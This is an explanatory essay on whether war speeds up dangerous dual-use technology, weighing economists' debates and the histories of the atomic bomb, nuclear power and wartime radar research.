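# Whether War Accelerates the Development of Dangerous Dual-Use Technology

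## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear fission is used in power stations and bombs, and a large rocket can carry a weather satellite or a warhead. Some of these technologies are more dangerous than ordinary weapons because their harmful use could kill people on a very large scale. Histories of the Second World War and the Cold War commonly credit those conflicts with nuclear energy, long-range rockets, radar and the electronic computer, and many readers have concluded from these examples that war generally speeds up the development of technology.

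Economists and historians have disputed for more than a century whether war speeds up the development of dangerous dual-use technology. If it does, a future war could bring forward new means of mass killing and leave less time to prepare safeguards against them. But the famous cases may be a poor guide to the next war if the claim holds only for some technologies and some kinds of conflict. Much of the dispute has been between people who meant different things by "speeds up".

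### Four claims in one

War increases total innovation if a country at war produces more research and invention across all fields than it would have produced at peace. Redirection is a shift of researchers and money from some fields to others, whether or not the total grows. Acceleration is the number of years by which war brought a particular technology forward. Deployment is turning something that works in a laboratory into equipment used at scale, and a war can bring about a great deal of it without any new discovery.

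Suppose a country does 100 units of research in peacetime, 80 of them civilian and 20 military. War breaks out and the figures become 40 and 80. Total research has risen by a fifth, to 120 units, which sounds modest, but weapons research has quadrupled. Of the 60 extra military units, 40 came straight out of civilian work. Now remove the growth. If the total had stayed at 100, with 40 civilian units and 60 military, weapons research would still have tripled. Redirection alone can therefore raise the danger, and a finding that war adds nothing to total innovation offers no comfort about weapons. (The units measure effort, not results: four times the money need not produce a weapon in a quarter of the time.)

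During the American Civil War, patents for military goods rose while the total number of patents fell. *The Impact of War on Resource Allocation* (Khan 2015) uses patents to track invention through the war. The United States granted 4,363 patents in 1860, 3,040 in 1861 and 3,781 in 1863. Between 1860 and 1863, patents for cannon, projectiles, small arms, cartridges and tents rose from 128 to 403, or from about 3 per cent of the total to about 11 per cent. Part of the overall fall reflects the loss of the South, where patenting dropped sharply. Patents surged after the war, to more than 12,300 in 1867, and Khan suggests that the fighting may only have delayed some new technologies.

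Khan also asked whether the war created inventors or diverted existing ones, and traced 1,359 patentees through the censuses of 1860 and 1870. About 58 per cent of the weapons inventors took out their first patent during the war, against roughly 40 per cent of inventors in general. Yet the weapons inventors also tended to have long careers, and more than a fifth of them held ten patents or more. These findings are somewhat hard to reconcile. Khan interprets them to mean that weapons drew more heavily on specialists who changed direction, while simpler war-related devices attracted newcomers, many of whom patented once and stopped.

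### Acceleration as the gap between two dates

Patent totals cannot show whether war brought a particular weapon forward. For that the calculation is a subtraction:

*acceleration = counterfactual date − actual date*

The counterfactual date is the year in which the technology would have arrived without the war. If a device first worked in 1944 but would otherwise have first worked in 1950, its acceleration is six years. A negative acceleration means that the war delayed the technology.

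A historian can usually find the actual date in records after deciding which event counts, since a laboratory demonstration, the first use in battle and the first commercial sale may be many years apart. The historian can only estimate the counterfactual date, based on how far research had got on the eve of war, who else was working on the problem and with what funding, and how quickly similar work moved in peacetime or in countries that stayed out of the fighting. The acceleration is as uncertain as that estimate. If the 1944 device might otherwise have arrived at any time between 1947 and 1960, its acceleration is between three and sixteen years.

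The phrase "without the war" is also vague. It could mean a world without the battles, without the rearmament that preceded them, or without the hostility that led governments to rearm.

### Fighting, preparation and rivalry

Fighting creates urgency, makes waste more acceptable and constantly tests equipment against an enemy. But it also takes young scientists into military service and cuts researchers off from colleagues abroad. Preparing for war brings orders and funding without most of those losses. A long rivalry such as the Cold War can sustain that funding for decades.

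American aviation shows how hard it is to separate the effects of fighting from those of military rivalry. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, credits research money from the Second World War and orders from the Korean War with hastening the move from propellers to jets in commercial aircraft. That is at least partly an effect of fighting. But as Ruttan recounted in a lecture the same year, Boeing solved the problem of paying for its 707 airliner by winning an Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers in flight. The tanker was part of the long preparation for a war with the Soviet Union that never came. So was ARPANET, the Defense Department computer network from which the Internet grew. Much of the money behind ARPANET would have remained without the fighting, but it would probably have gone if there had been no rivalry either.

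A war may also end before it can produce any new technology. In a 2015 discussion on the academic blog Crooked Timber, one reader contrasted two American aircraft. The B-29 bomber went from conception in 1939 to mass production by 1943, while the A-10, a simpler aircraft that grew out of experience in Vietnam, entered service two years after the fall of Saigon. Another reader objected that the B-29 was developed quickly because the government spent enormous sums on it and accepted engines that kept catching fire, and that a modern fighter could be developed just as quickly under the same conditions. These are blog comments rather than research, but they raise a real question about whether modern development is inherently slow or whether nobody has been desperate enough since to speed it up.

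### From Sombart to Ruttan

In *Krieg und Kapitalismus* ("War and Capitalism"), the German economist Werner Sombart (1913) made the classic case that war can drive economic development. He counted only 46 years without war in Europe across the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and asked how far capitalism was a result of war rather than its cause. He argued that war ruined villages and drew private savings into government debt, but that the new standing armies became mass customers for weapons, food, cloth and ships, and so created a market on which capitalist production could grow.

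Sombart had less to say about technology. He closed the book by suggesting that military demand for iron and ships had stripped Europe of its forests, and that the shortage of wood drove people to burn coal and to smelt iron with coke. Diebolt, Diebolt and Mishra (2026), in *Werner Sombart and the Deep Origins of Creative Destruction*, treat that passage as an early form of the idea that capitalism renews itself by destroying its older industries. But Sombart's argument is about scarcity, not military research. He also claimed a dominant role for military interests only up to about the end of the eighteenth century, so his thesis would need considerable extension to cover radar or rockets.

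John U. Nef, an American economic historian, replied in *War and Human Progress* (1950), which the Society for the History of Technology's *John U. Nef* describes as a response to the Second World War and the atomic bomb. As Khan summarises the argument, wartime technologies rested on existing ideas, and war diverted inventors from more productive work and could even destroy the capacity for new ideas. Nef could thus accept that war deploys existing ideas and redirects inventors while denying that it increases the total amount of invention. Joel Mokyr, a historian of technology, sided with Nef in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2013) reprints. His evidence was that the most warlike states of the century before the Industrial Revolution, among them Louis XIV's France and Frederick the Great's Prussia, gained little technology from their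 expensive wars.

In the 1960s, a US Defense Department study known as HINDSIGHT examined twenty major weapons systems and found that military need had prompted most of the research behind them. The National Science Foundation then commissioned studies that found earlier science with no military purpose had mattered far more. Ruttan attributes the disagreement to how far back the studies looked, which was about twenty years for HINDSIGHT and much longer for the others. A short window captures the deployment of a technology but misses the earlier discoveries that made it possible. Neither kind of study establishes when the technology would have been developed without war.

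Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, says he gave up Nef's view with considerable reluctance. His book follows six general-purpose technologies (technologies that spread across many industries): interchangeable parts and mass production, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the Internet, and the space industries. He argues that without American military research and purchasing, each would have been developed commercially much later, and nuclear power perhaps not at all. The lecture emphasizes purchasing more than research. Early versions of a new technology are expensive and unreliable, but if a buyer takes them anyway, manufacturers learn by making them and costs fall until civilians can afford the product.

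This thesis is narrower than the book's title suggests. Ruttan was explaining American commercial technology, not the arrival of weapons. He did not call military spending an efficient route to civilian products, and he did not deny its heavy cost to the rest of the economy. When asked whether it would take a major war, or the threat of one, to mobilise the resources for new technologies of this kind, he answered "it may". His counterfactuals are narrative judgements, which he preferred to the statistical studies of military research. Several of those studies had found very low returns.

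### The replies to Ruttan

Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, disputed the counterfactuals one by one. Interchangeable parts had civilian precedents in printing type, Dutch shipbuilding and clockmaking. Passenger airships were flying before 1914, and military demand may have locked aviation into the aeroplane when civilians might have preferred another design. The military also funded failures such as the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield the United States pursued in the 1980s, which had produced no general-purpose technology. The researchers the military hired were unavailable for civilian projects that might have developed the same technologies.

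The two economists come closest to a testable disagreement over the Internet. Ruttan thought that without military support it might have arrived at least a decade later. Brauer answered that J. C. R. Licklider, who had published the guiding vision for interactive computing before the Pentagon hired him in 1962, would have pursued it elsewhere. He added that the government could have given the money to the National Science Foundation, which took over part of the network research in the 1980s. This shows that a civilian route existed, but not that anyone would have paid for it in the 1960s, and the length of the delay depends on whether someone would have. Much of Brauer's review has the same limit, because showing that a technology would have come anyway does not establish how much later.

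Robert Higgs, an economic historian, made a different complaint in a review that Mises Wire's *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth* reproduces. He wrote that Ruttan had studied government subsidy and purchasing rather than war, and that the military label mattered only because American politics had released its largest research budgets under that heading. If Higgs is right, a peacetime programme of the same size could achieve the same results, though war would still contribute by making the programme politically possible. Higgs also objected that Ruttan had chosen six fields in which he already knew the government to have been important, and had never worked out whether the total return, military and commercial together, justified the spending.

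### Opportunity cost and the missing failures

Both reviews rely on the idea of opportunity cost, meaning what the same people and money would otherwise have produced. The Australian economist John Quiggin applied it to war in the post that opened the Crooked Timber discussion. Quiggin argued that penicillin, nuclear energy, computers and jet aircraft all rested on research from the 1920s and 1930s, and that the war contributed a massive push to apply it. War favours the "D" in R&D at the expense of the "R". This can produce impressive short-run results, but it takes scientists away from the kind of fundamental research that made those results possible.

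Quiggin's readers objected that opportunity cost depends on what people would have done with the resources, not what they could have done, and that governments in peacetime might never have spent such sums on science. One reader added that the wartime programmes used far more money and labour than basic research had ever employed, so most of these resources must have come from household consumption and postponed investment. Both points are fair about money but weaker about experienced scientists, because no government can double their number in a year.

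The usual list of wartime inventions leaves out this loss, which is a selection error. In the 100-unit example, a historian writing after the war can point to whatever the 80 military units produced, but not to what the 40 lost civilian units would have produced. Higgs also points out that authors choose fields where the military was prominent, and Brauer that they pass over expensive failures. For these reasons, a list of successes would look much the same whether war had helped or harmed technology as a whole.

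The error matters less for a claim about one weapon. A war that slowed invention overall could still have produced the atomic bomb years early. A fair test of the broader claims has to start with the research under way before a war and follow all of it, including the projects that finished late or never resumed. Khan's patent counts partly meet this standard because they cover every invention that reached the Patent Office, not only the ironclads and repeating rifles that historians remember.

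## Emergency funding and the atomic bomb

People who argue that war speeds up dangerous technology most often cite the atomic bomb. In December 1938, nine months before the war in Europe began, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium atoms split in two when neutrons strike them. Six and a half years later, the United States exploded a bomb based on this process. The war played no part in the discovery, but it may have greatly sped up the steps that followed.

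### From fission to the Trinity test

Physicists understood the Berlin result within weeks. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), a short official history from the US Department of Energy, describes how Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that each split released a great deal of energy. Meitner was a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden. Frisch named the process fission. A splitting atom also releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. This chain reaction produces steady heat if it is controlled and can cause an explosion if it is not.

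The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret because of its military uses. It could not stay secret once fission was public. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had the idea independently within about a week. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going.

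Nobody yet knew whether a bomb could be small enough to use. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter isotope that fissions much more readily. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that an explosion would take 44 tons of material. Early in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, considered nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, which can spread the reaction before its heat blows the metal apart. They estimated that a pound or two would be enough. The figure was much too low, but their reasoning was sound, and they sent it to the British government as a secret memorandum instead of publishing it.

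In response, Britain set up the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The committee got the physics roughly right but greatly underestimated the cost, which may have made the project easier to approve. It expected a plant capable of making ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants eventually cost more than forty times as much.

American officials were slow to act. Szilard had helped Albert Einstein write a letter warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and an adviser brought it to President Roosevelt in October 1939. Roosevelt set up a uranium committee, but for three years the work had little money. When the MAUD report arrived, the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody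 had answered, and he and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed the case in Washington. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the army-run effort to build the bomb, and the project got the highest priority for supplies. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction that December. The first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test.

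According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before Groves took over and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Europe was at war throughout the earlier period. The war made it possible to consider spending the larger sum, but officials released it only after a credible estimate from Britain and determined lobbying.

### What the money bought

The Manhattan Project was a crash programme, one that accepts high cost and duplicated effort to finish sooner. It pursued two bomb fuels at once, uranium-235 and plutonium. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and because it is a different element, chemical reactions can separate it from the uranium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent, so separating them takes far more work.

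At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project built three kinds of uranium separation plant. The electromagnetic plant sent charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. Physicists already used this method in the laboratory, but by Gosling's figures a single instrument of the 1940 type would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. The project therefore built huge versions of the instrument in large numbers. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler's Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that the magnet coils used more than 12,000 tons of silver on loan from the US Treasury, and that the plant eventually had 4,800 operators for its vacuum tanks alone. Another plant pumped uranium gas through metal membranes with millions of tiny holes, and a smaller one separated the isotopes by heat.

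Construction began while basic questions were still open. The workforce building the gas plant, one of the largest buildings in the world, peaked in April 1944, but the plant received no gas until January 1945 because the membranes were difficult to make. At Hanford, in Washington State, the government began acquiring land for plutonium reactors in February 1943, only two months after Fermi's experiment. The project also paid for four plants to produce heavy water, in case graphite proved unsuitable for slowing neutrons in the reactors. Graphite worked, and the heavy water went largely unused.

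The plutonium programme came close to failure. Hanford was already under construction when physicists found that its plutonium would contain another isotope, plutonium-240, which tends to start the chain reaction too early. A gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another would be too slow, and the bomb would fizzle. The design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, turned instead to implosion, in which shaped explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. The detonators had to fire within about a microsecond of one another. Ord suggests that physicists might have abandoned plutonium altogether if they had foreseen the problem sooner.

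The Trinity device used plutonium, so the uranium effort did little to bring forward the first explosion, although Popp and colleagues estimate that uranium work took two thirds of the project's money and labour. That work was insurance, since nobody in 1942 could have known which fuel would prove unnecessary.

Haste may also have prevented the use of a cheaper method. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* includes the claim that another six months of work on centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning them, would have produced a bomb by the spring of 1944. Groves had instead chosen the gas plant before anyone could make its membranes. Ord gives the claim some support, noting that small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work after the war with only minor innovations, and that the machines proved about fifty times more efficient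 than the alternatives. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. A wartime centrifuge is therefore plausible, but to produce a bomb by spring 1944, engineers would also have had to find the right design quickly and build a full plant without serious trouble.

### Factories, workers and scientists

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on making fuel for the bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, puts total spending at $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, of which 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge and 21 per cent to Hanford, the two fuel production sites. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos received 4 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the total went on building and equipping facilities rather than running them. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, concludes that the project was more an industrial undertaking than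 a scientific one.

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a formerly secret personnel report to show that the workforce reached 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was very high, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. Yet the project cost little compared with the rest of the war. Ord calculates that spending peaked at about 0.4 per cent of national output and that the total equalled nine days of American war expenditure. In peacetime, that would have been an extraordinary sum to spend on an unproven weapon.

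Builders were easier to hire than physicists. Scientific work accounted for only about 8 per cent of the cost, but Ord argues that no country could have gained many more elite scientists between the discovery of fission and the end of the war. Radar research also needed them. Atomic fission was one of dozens of programmes that began under the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency described in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2020). The United States was fortunate in its supply of scientists, partly because it had many well-funded universities and partly because Nazi persecution had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe before the war.

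### The wartime programmes that did not produce a bomb

Britain, Japan, the Soviet Union and Germany all investigated the bomb during the war, but none built one before it ended. Britain led on theory until 1941 but could not afford the factories while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to join the American project. Japan began serious work in 1941 and soon had about 100 researchers on the problem, but it was short of uranium, and the project lost priority as other shortages grew worse.

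War initially set back the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, but it gave the work much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. When the programme recovered in 1943, it had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Soviet physicists also believed that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. Spies in the Allied programme showed them in 1943 that natural uranium would work. The physicists then quickly found the more efficient arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice.

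Germany is the most important comparison, because it had excellent physicists, an early start and, after 1940, control of the world's main heavy-water plant, in Norway. Its army took over uranium research at the outbreak of war. But the entire wartime budget was about 10 million marks, no more than the nearly $8 million the United States spent on electricity for Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant alone. German physicists also measured graphite incorrectly and ruled it out, which left them dependent on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the supply.

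Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never tried to build an atomic bomb, rather than that it tried and failed. Its scientists produced nothing like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no sound estimate on which to base a decision. An army report of February 1942, which drew on some 140 secret papers, praised the prospects of a plutonium explosive but described no work on it. The army gave up the project at about this time, after an order to stop research that would not help in the current war. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the programme, thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, but Popp and colleagues disagree sharply. Walker's view is hard to reconcile with the lack of any German calculation of how a bomb would work, since Frisch and Peierls had managed one in a few days with no official backing.

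Wellerstein considers the missing factories much more important than any gap in German understanding. The two explanations fit together reasonably well, because a government is unlikely to build factories for a weapon that nobody has described to it. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive project by about mid-1940. But Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for a new weapon, so it did not feel the urgency that fear created in Britain and the United States.

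The fear of a German atomic bomb was mostly mistaken, and some of the evidence against it was available at the time. Peierls read German physics journals during the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no large project, because too many of its best physicists were still publishing ordinary work. But the journals could have been a deception. By 1944 the Manhattan Project had so much momentum that doubts about the German threat were unlikely to stop it. War can therefore accelerate a weapon's development even when the race with the enemy is imagined.

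### How far the war brought the bomb forward

Later bomb programmes give some idea of how long the work takes without an emergency on the scale of the Second World War. The table dates each programme from the decision or reorganisation that historians commonly treat as the start of full-scale weapons work. Other starting dates are defensible, because every programme grew out of earlier research.

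| Country | Start | First test | Time taken | Advantages over the first builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 1942 | July 1945 | 2 years 10 months | None |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Detailed spying, captured German uranium |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months | Published American reports |
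| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | Soviet technical help until 1960 |

All four of the later builders knew that a bomb was possible. Ord calls that fact one of the most important secrets of the war, because a government that did not know it risked spending a fortune for nothing. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme as soon as Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work. Historians often estimate that Soviet spies also saved the programme one or two years. Richard Rhodes, who wrote the best-known history of the bomb, favours two.

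A rough estimate of the acceleration depends on how long the bomb would have taken to build and when the decision to build it would have been made. The Soviet, British and French programmes took between four and six years. If a first builder working at their pace had needed one or two more years, the estimated time that spying saved the Soviet Union, the first test would have come five to eight years after the decision. This adjustment is crude, because knowing that a bomb works is not the same as having its blueprints.

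If international tension had still led the United States to decide in 1942 to build the bomb, but without emergency funding, the first test would have come between 1947 and 1950, two to five years later than it did. If governments had instead waited until 1947 to decide, while scientists built research reactors and learned about plutonium, the test would have come between 1952 and 1955, seven to ten years later than it did. Together, these assumptions give an acceleration of two to ten years. Using China's pace as the upper limit would extend the range to about fourteen years, but China in 1955 was much poorer than the United States.

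The upper half of the two-to-ten-year range seems more likely than the lower. Even with a war in Europe and a warning from Einstein, the American government barely funded the work for three years, and a government at peace would probably have been even more cautious. Ruttan (2005), in *Military Procurement and Technology Development*, finds it exceedingly difficult to imagine the United States mounting such an effort without the German threat. He also cites Chauncey Starr, an experienced observer of the nuclear industry, who speculated that without the threat of war, fission would have remained mostly a subject for academic journals. If Starr was right, the war could have sped up development by much more than ten years.

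But the bomb was also becoming easier to build. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) argues that the cost of a new advance generally falls exponentially over time, so that it goes from impossible to inevitable, and that the Manhattan Project began just as the bomb was becoming possible. Centrifuges, for example, would have made uranium-235 far cheaper for any government that became interested in a bomb in the 1950s. This example is not independent of the war, however, because the teams that perfected centrifuges worked in the two countries racing to build nuclear weapons.

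Governments also wasted time early in the war. Popp and colleagues think that a well-organised and well-funded programme could have done the groundwork of 1939 to 1942 in much less than three years. The bomb came earlier than it likely would have in peacetime, but a government that had acted on the Frisch–Peierls memorandum at once might have built it sooner.

These estimates are for a world without the fighting or the emergency, but with some hostility between the great powers. In a world without Hitler, many of the refugee physicists would have stayed in Europe and nobody would have feared a Nazi bomb. No reasonable calculation can put a date on the bomb in that world. The hydrogen bomb, which was a product of the Cold War, is a separate case.

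### Submarines and the nuclear power station

The wartime reactors made plutonium, not electricity, and the first power stations came about a decade after Trinity. The Soviet Union connected a small one at Obninsk to the grid in 1954. Britain followed in 1956 with Calder Hall, built mainly to make plutonium for weapons. The first full-scale American station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957. Neither the US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over nuclear research after the war, nor the power companies had shown much enthusiasm for nuclear electricity at first.

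Shippingport's design came from the navy. In 1950 the US Navy chose a light-water reactor for its first nuclear submarine. This type of reactor uses ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons, and it needs enriched uranium, which the wartime plants at Oak Ridge had made available. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, an essay in the newsletter Slow Boring, explains that a submarine needs a compact reactor that lets it stay under water for very long periods, and that the cost of the power hardly matters. A power station has to compete with coal on cost, but its reactor doesn't need to be compact or light.

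By 1962 the United States had seven prototype power stations in operation, using various coolants and materials for slowing neutrons. By the middle of the decade this experimentation had ended, and two light-water designs, one from Westinghouse and one from General Electric, had become the standard. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the early lead from submarine work had locked the industry into light water. Lock-in occurs when each order for a technology makes the next one cheaper, as manufacturers gain experience, and customers come to trust the familiar design. A technology that starts ahead for unrelated reasons can then stay ahead of a better one. In Ruttan's summary of the argument, it was too late for the alternatives by the time they could have become viable.

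The light-water reactor undoubtedly has naval origins, but it is harder to show that another design would have done better. Britain built gas-cooled reactors and Canada built heavy-water ones, and neither type came close to displacing light water worldwide. This outcome is consistent both with light water being a good choice, as critics of Cowan can argue, and with lock-in, so sales figures cannot show which explanation is right.

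Ruttan claims that nuclear power would not have come at all without the military. He relies partly on the writer Robert Pool, who reasoned that without a weapons programme the United States would not have built enrichment plants, and that without enriched uranium it would probably have had neither a nuclear navy nor nuclear power stations. The argument holds for light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium, but not for nuclear power in general. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water can run on natural uranium, as Calder Hall did.

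There is also good evidence that people wanted nuclear power before they wanted plutonium. Ord notes that all five powers working on fission began reactor research before they knew a reactor could make bomb fuel, and that one of their aims was to produce power. The German army's 1942 report listed ship propulsion and stationary power among the uses of a working reactor. This interest makes "not at all" too strong, though it might have led only to small research machines, as Starr believed.

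The Slow Boring essay takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that without the war, commercial reactors would have come later but spread more widely, because engineers would have designed them for cheap electricity and governments would have regulated them alongside other power stations. It also blames the association with bombs for much of the later public opposition. The industry did fare badly in the United States, where inflation-adjusted construction costs quadrupled in little more than a decade and utilities ordered no new plants for many years after 1978. But Ruttan attributes the halt to safety, health and environmental concerns, and an industry with civilian origins would have faced many of these too.

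The war probably brought forward the first nuclear power stations, since it paid for the first large reactors, the enrichment plants and the training of a generation of engineers. It probably sped up nuclear power less than it sped up the bomb, and the effect is less certain. Military needs also helped determine which kind of reactor the world built, and nobody has been able to show whether that led to more nuclear electricity or less.

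## Organised research and radar

Radar already worked when the Second World War began, unlike the atomic bomb. By 1936 engineers in Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan had detected ships or aircraft with radio waves, mostly in secret from one another. The war led engineers to develop a more compact and precise kind of radar, and militaries to deploy it in huge numbers. Radar does not kill on a large scale by itself, but it guided bombers to cities, and radar fuses set off the atomic bombs over Japan.

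### Radar before the war

A radar transmitter sends out short pulses of radio waves, and a receiver picks up the echoes that come back from solid objects. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance:

*distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2*

The division by two accounts for the journey out and back. An echo that returns after a thousandth of a second has come from an object 150 kilometres away.

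Inventors understood the principle of radar long before anyone would pay for it. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device that detected ships by radio, but shipping lines declined to buy it. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, explains that the lines were short of capital and that their ships could already contact one another by wireless. Serious development came in the 1930s, mostly from armed forces. A German firm began radar research for the navy in 1934, and late that year an engineer at the US Naval Research Laboratory detected an aircraft a mile away.

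Britain developed radar because it feared bombers. An Air Ministry committee under the chemist Henry Tizard began looking for a defence in January 1935. Robert Watson Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, investigated a death ray and found it would need far too much power. His staff then recalled that an aircraft had reflected radio signals during Post Office experiments. A successful test followed in February. By the end of the year the Treasury had provided £60,000 for the first five stations of Chain Home, a line of coastal radar stations. When war broke out in September 1939 there were 18, stretching from the English Channel to the Scottish border, and radar contracts had reached £10 million.

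Chain Home therefore came from rearmament, and the fighting did not speed it up. Without the German threat, the Treasury would have had little reason to pay for it. But four countries developed radar within a few years of one another, so the idea was probably ready to be developed, and some navy or shipping company would have taken it up before long.

German radar sets were technically better than British ones in 1939, but Britain used its radar much better. In trials at Biggin Hill airfield between 1936 and 1938, air force officers and civilian scientists worked out how to discard contradictory reports, plot a bomber's track and direct fighters towards it by radio. Radar reports could eventually pass through headquarters to the fighter stations in as little as four minutes. Germany connected its radar to a slower network designed for ground observers, and did not centralise its air defences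 until February 1944.

### Short waves and the cavity magnetron

Chain Home used wavelengths of around ten metres and needed masts 100 metres high, according to the Science Museum Group's *Original cavity magnetron*. No aircraft could carry equipment that large. Tizard had realised in 1936 that if Chain Home worked by day, an enemy would switch to bombing at night, and fighters would then need their own radar.

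The width of a radio beam, measured in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A dish one metre across, small enough for the nose of an aircraft, gives a beam of about 6 degrees at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of Britain's early airborne sets, the same beam would need an antenna 15 metres across. A broad beam also strikes the ground, and the echoes can hide a nearby aircraft. Engineers in several countries understood this, but none had a transmitter powerful enough at such short wavelengths. The best American device produced about one watt at 10 centimetres.

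Soon after war broke out, Mark Oliphant's team at Birmingham University was asked to develop a better microwave source. Oliphant later pressed the case for the atomic bomb in Washington. Two members of his team, John Randall and Harry Boot, built the cavity magnetron. Electrons leave a hot rod at the centre of a copper block, and a magnet bends their paths so that they sweep past the openings of several round holes. This makes the electric field in the holes oscillate, much as air vibrates when someone blows across the neck of a bottle. The dimensions of the holes determine the wavelength. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2024), the first cavity magnetron produced 400 watts at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres on 21 February 1940. *GEC Wembley Laboratories and the Cavity Magnetron*, a history from the IET, an engineering society, recounts that the experimenters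 could hardly believe they were seeing microwave power.

The war prompted this work but may not have brought the magnetron forward by much. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) traces the basic device to 1916. The IMechE's *Radar and the development of the cavity magnetron* describes the many versions that engineers in Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union developed in the 1930s. Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* mentions civilian interest before the war, when companies such as RCA were experimenting with microwave collision warning. A powerful magnetron would probably have appeared within a few years anyway. Producing thousands of airborne radar sets would have taken much longer, because no peacetime customer wanted so many.

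### The Tizard mission and the Radiation Laboratory

Britain lacked the money and factories to make the magnetron in large numbers, according to the Science Museum's *1940s the cavity magnetron*. After the fall of France, the British government offered to exchange technical secrets with the still neutral United States, and in September 1940 Tizard led a mission that took a magnetron to Washington. The American army and navy expected to learn little about radar. But a committee under Alfred Loomis, a rich lawyer with a private physics laboratory, had already searched for a strong microwave source and found none, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Tests at Bell Laboratories showed that the magnetron could produce pulses of about 15 kilowatts.

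Within weeks the committee arranged for a central laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its founders called it the Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, so that outsiders would think it worked on nuclear physics, a field that seemed too immature to affect the war. It started in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, and by early January its first experimental set was picking up echoes from the Boston skyline. At its peak it employed nearly 4,000 people. MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE* credits it with more than 100 radar systems and almost half of the radar deployed in the war. Manufacturers built about $1.5 billion worth of equipment to its designs.

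Some claims about the laboratory's military contribution are too generous. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which inherited many of its staff, credits airborne radar with turning the tide against German submarines, which sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only 9 in September and October 1943 combined. The Pentagon study also credits codebreaking, operational research and powerful searchlights on aircraft. It finds that an older British radar with a longer wavelength had already made Germany's losses in submarine warfare far heavier.

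### How OSRD worked

The Rad Lab was the largest project of OSRD, the wartime research agency. Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator, had persuaded President Roosevelt to create its forerunner, the National Defense Research Committee, in June 1940. OSRD replaced the committee a year later and took on development and medicine as well as research. It ran few laboratories itself and paid universities and companies to do the work. This was a radical step for a government that had funded almost no outside research except in agriculture.

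Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, count more than 2,200 OSRD contracts between 1940 and 1945. At the height of the war the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the pre-war share. Yet OSRD spent about $536 million in all, less than a third of the cost of the atomic bomb. The money was also very concentrated, with MIT alone receiving 23 per cent.

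Most weapons projects began in small sections where civilian specialists met military officers who knew the problem. A section drew up a plan, a committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. His first test was whether a project would help win the current war. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time.

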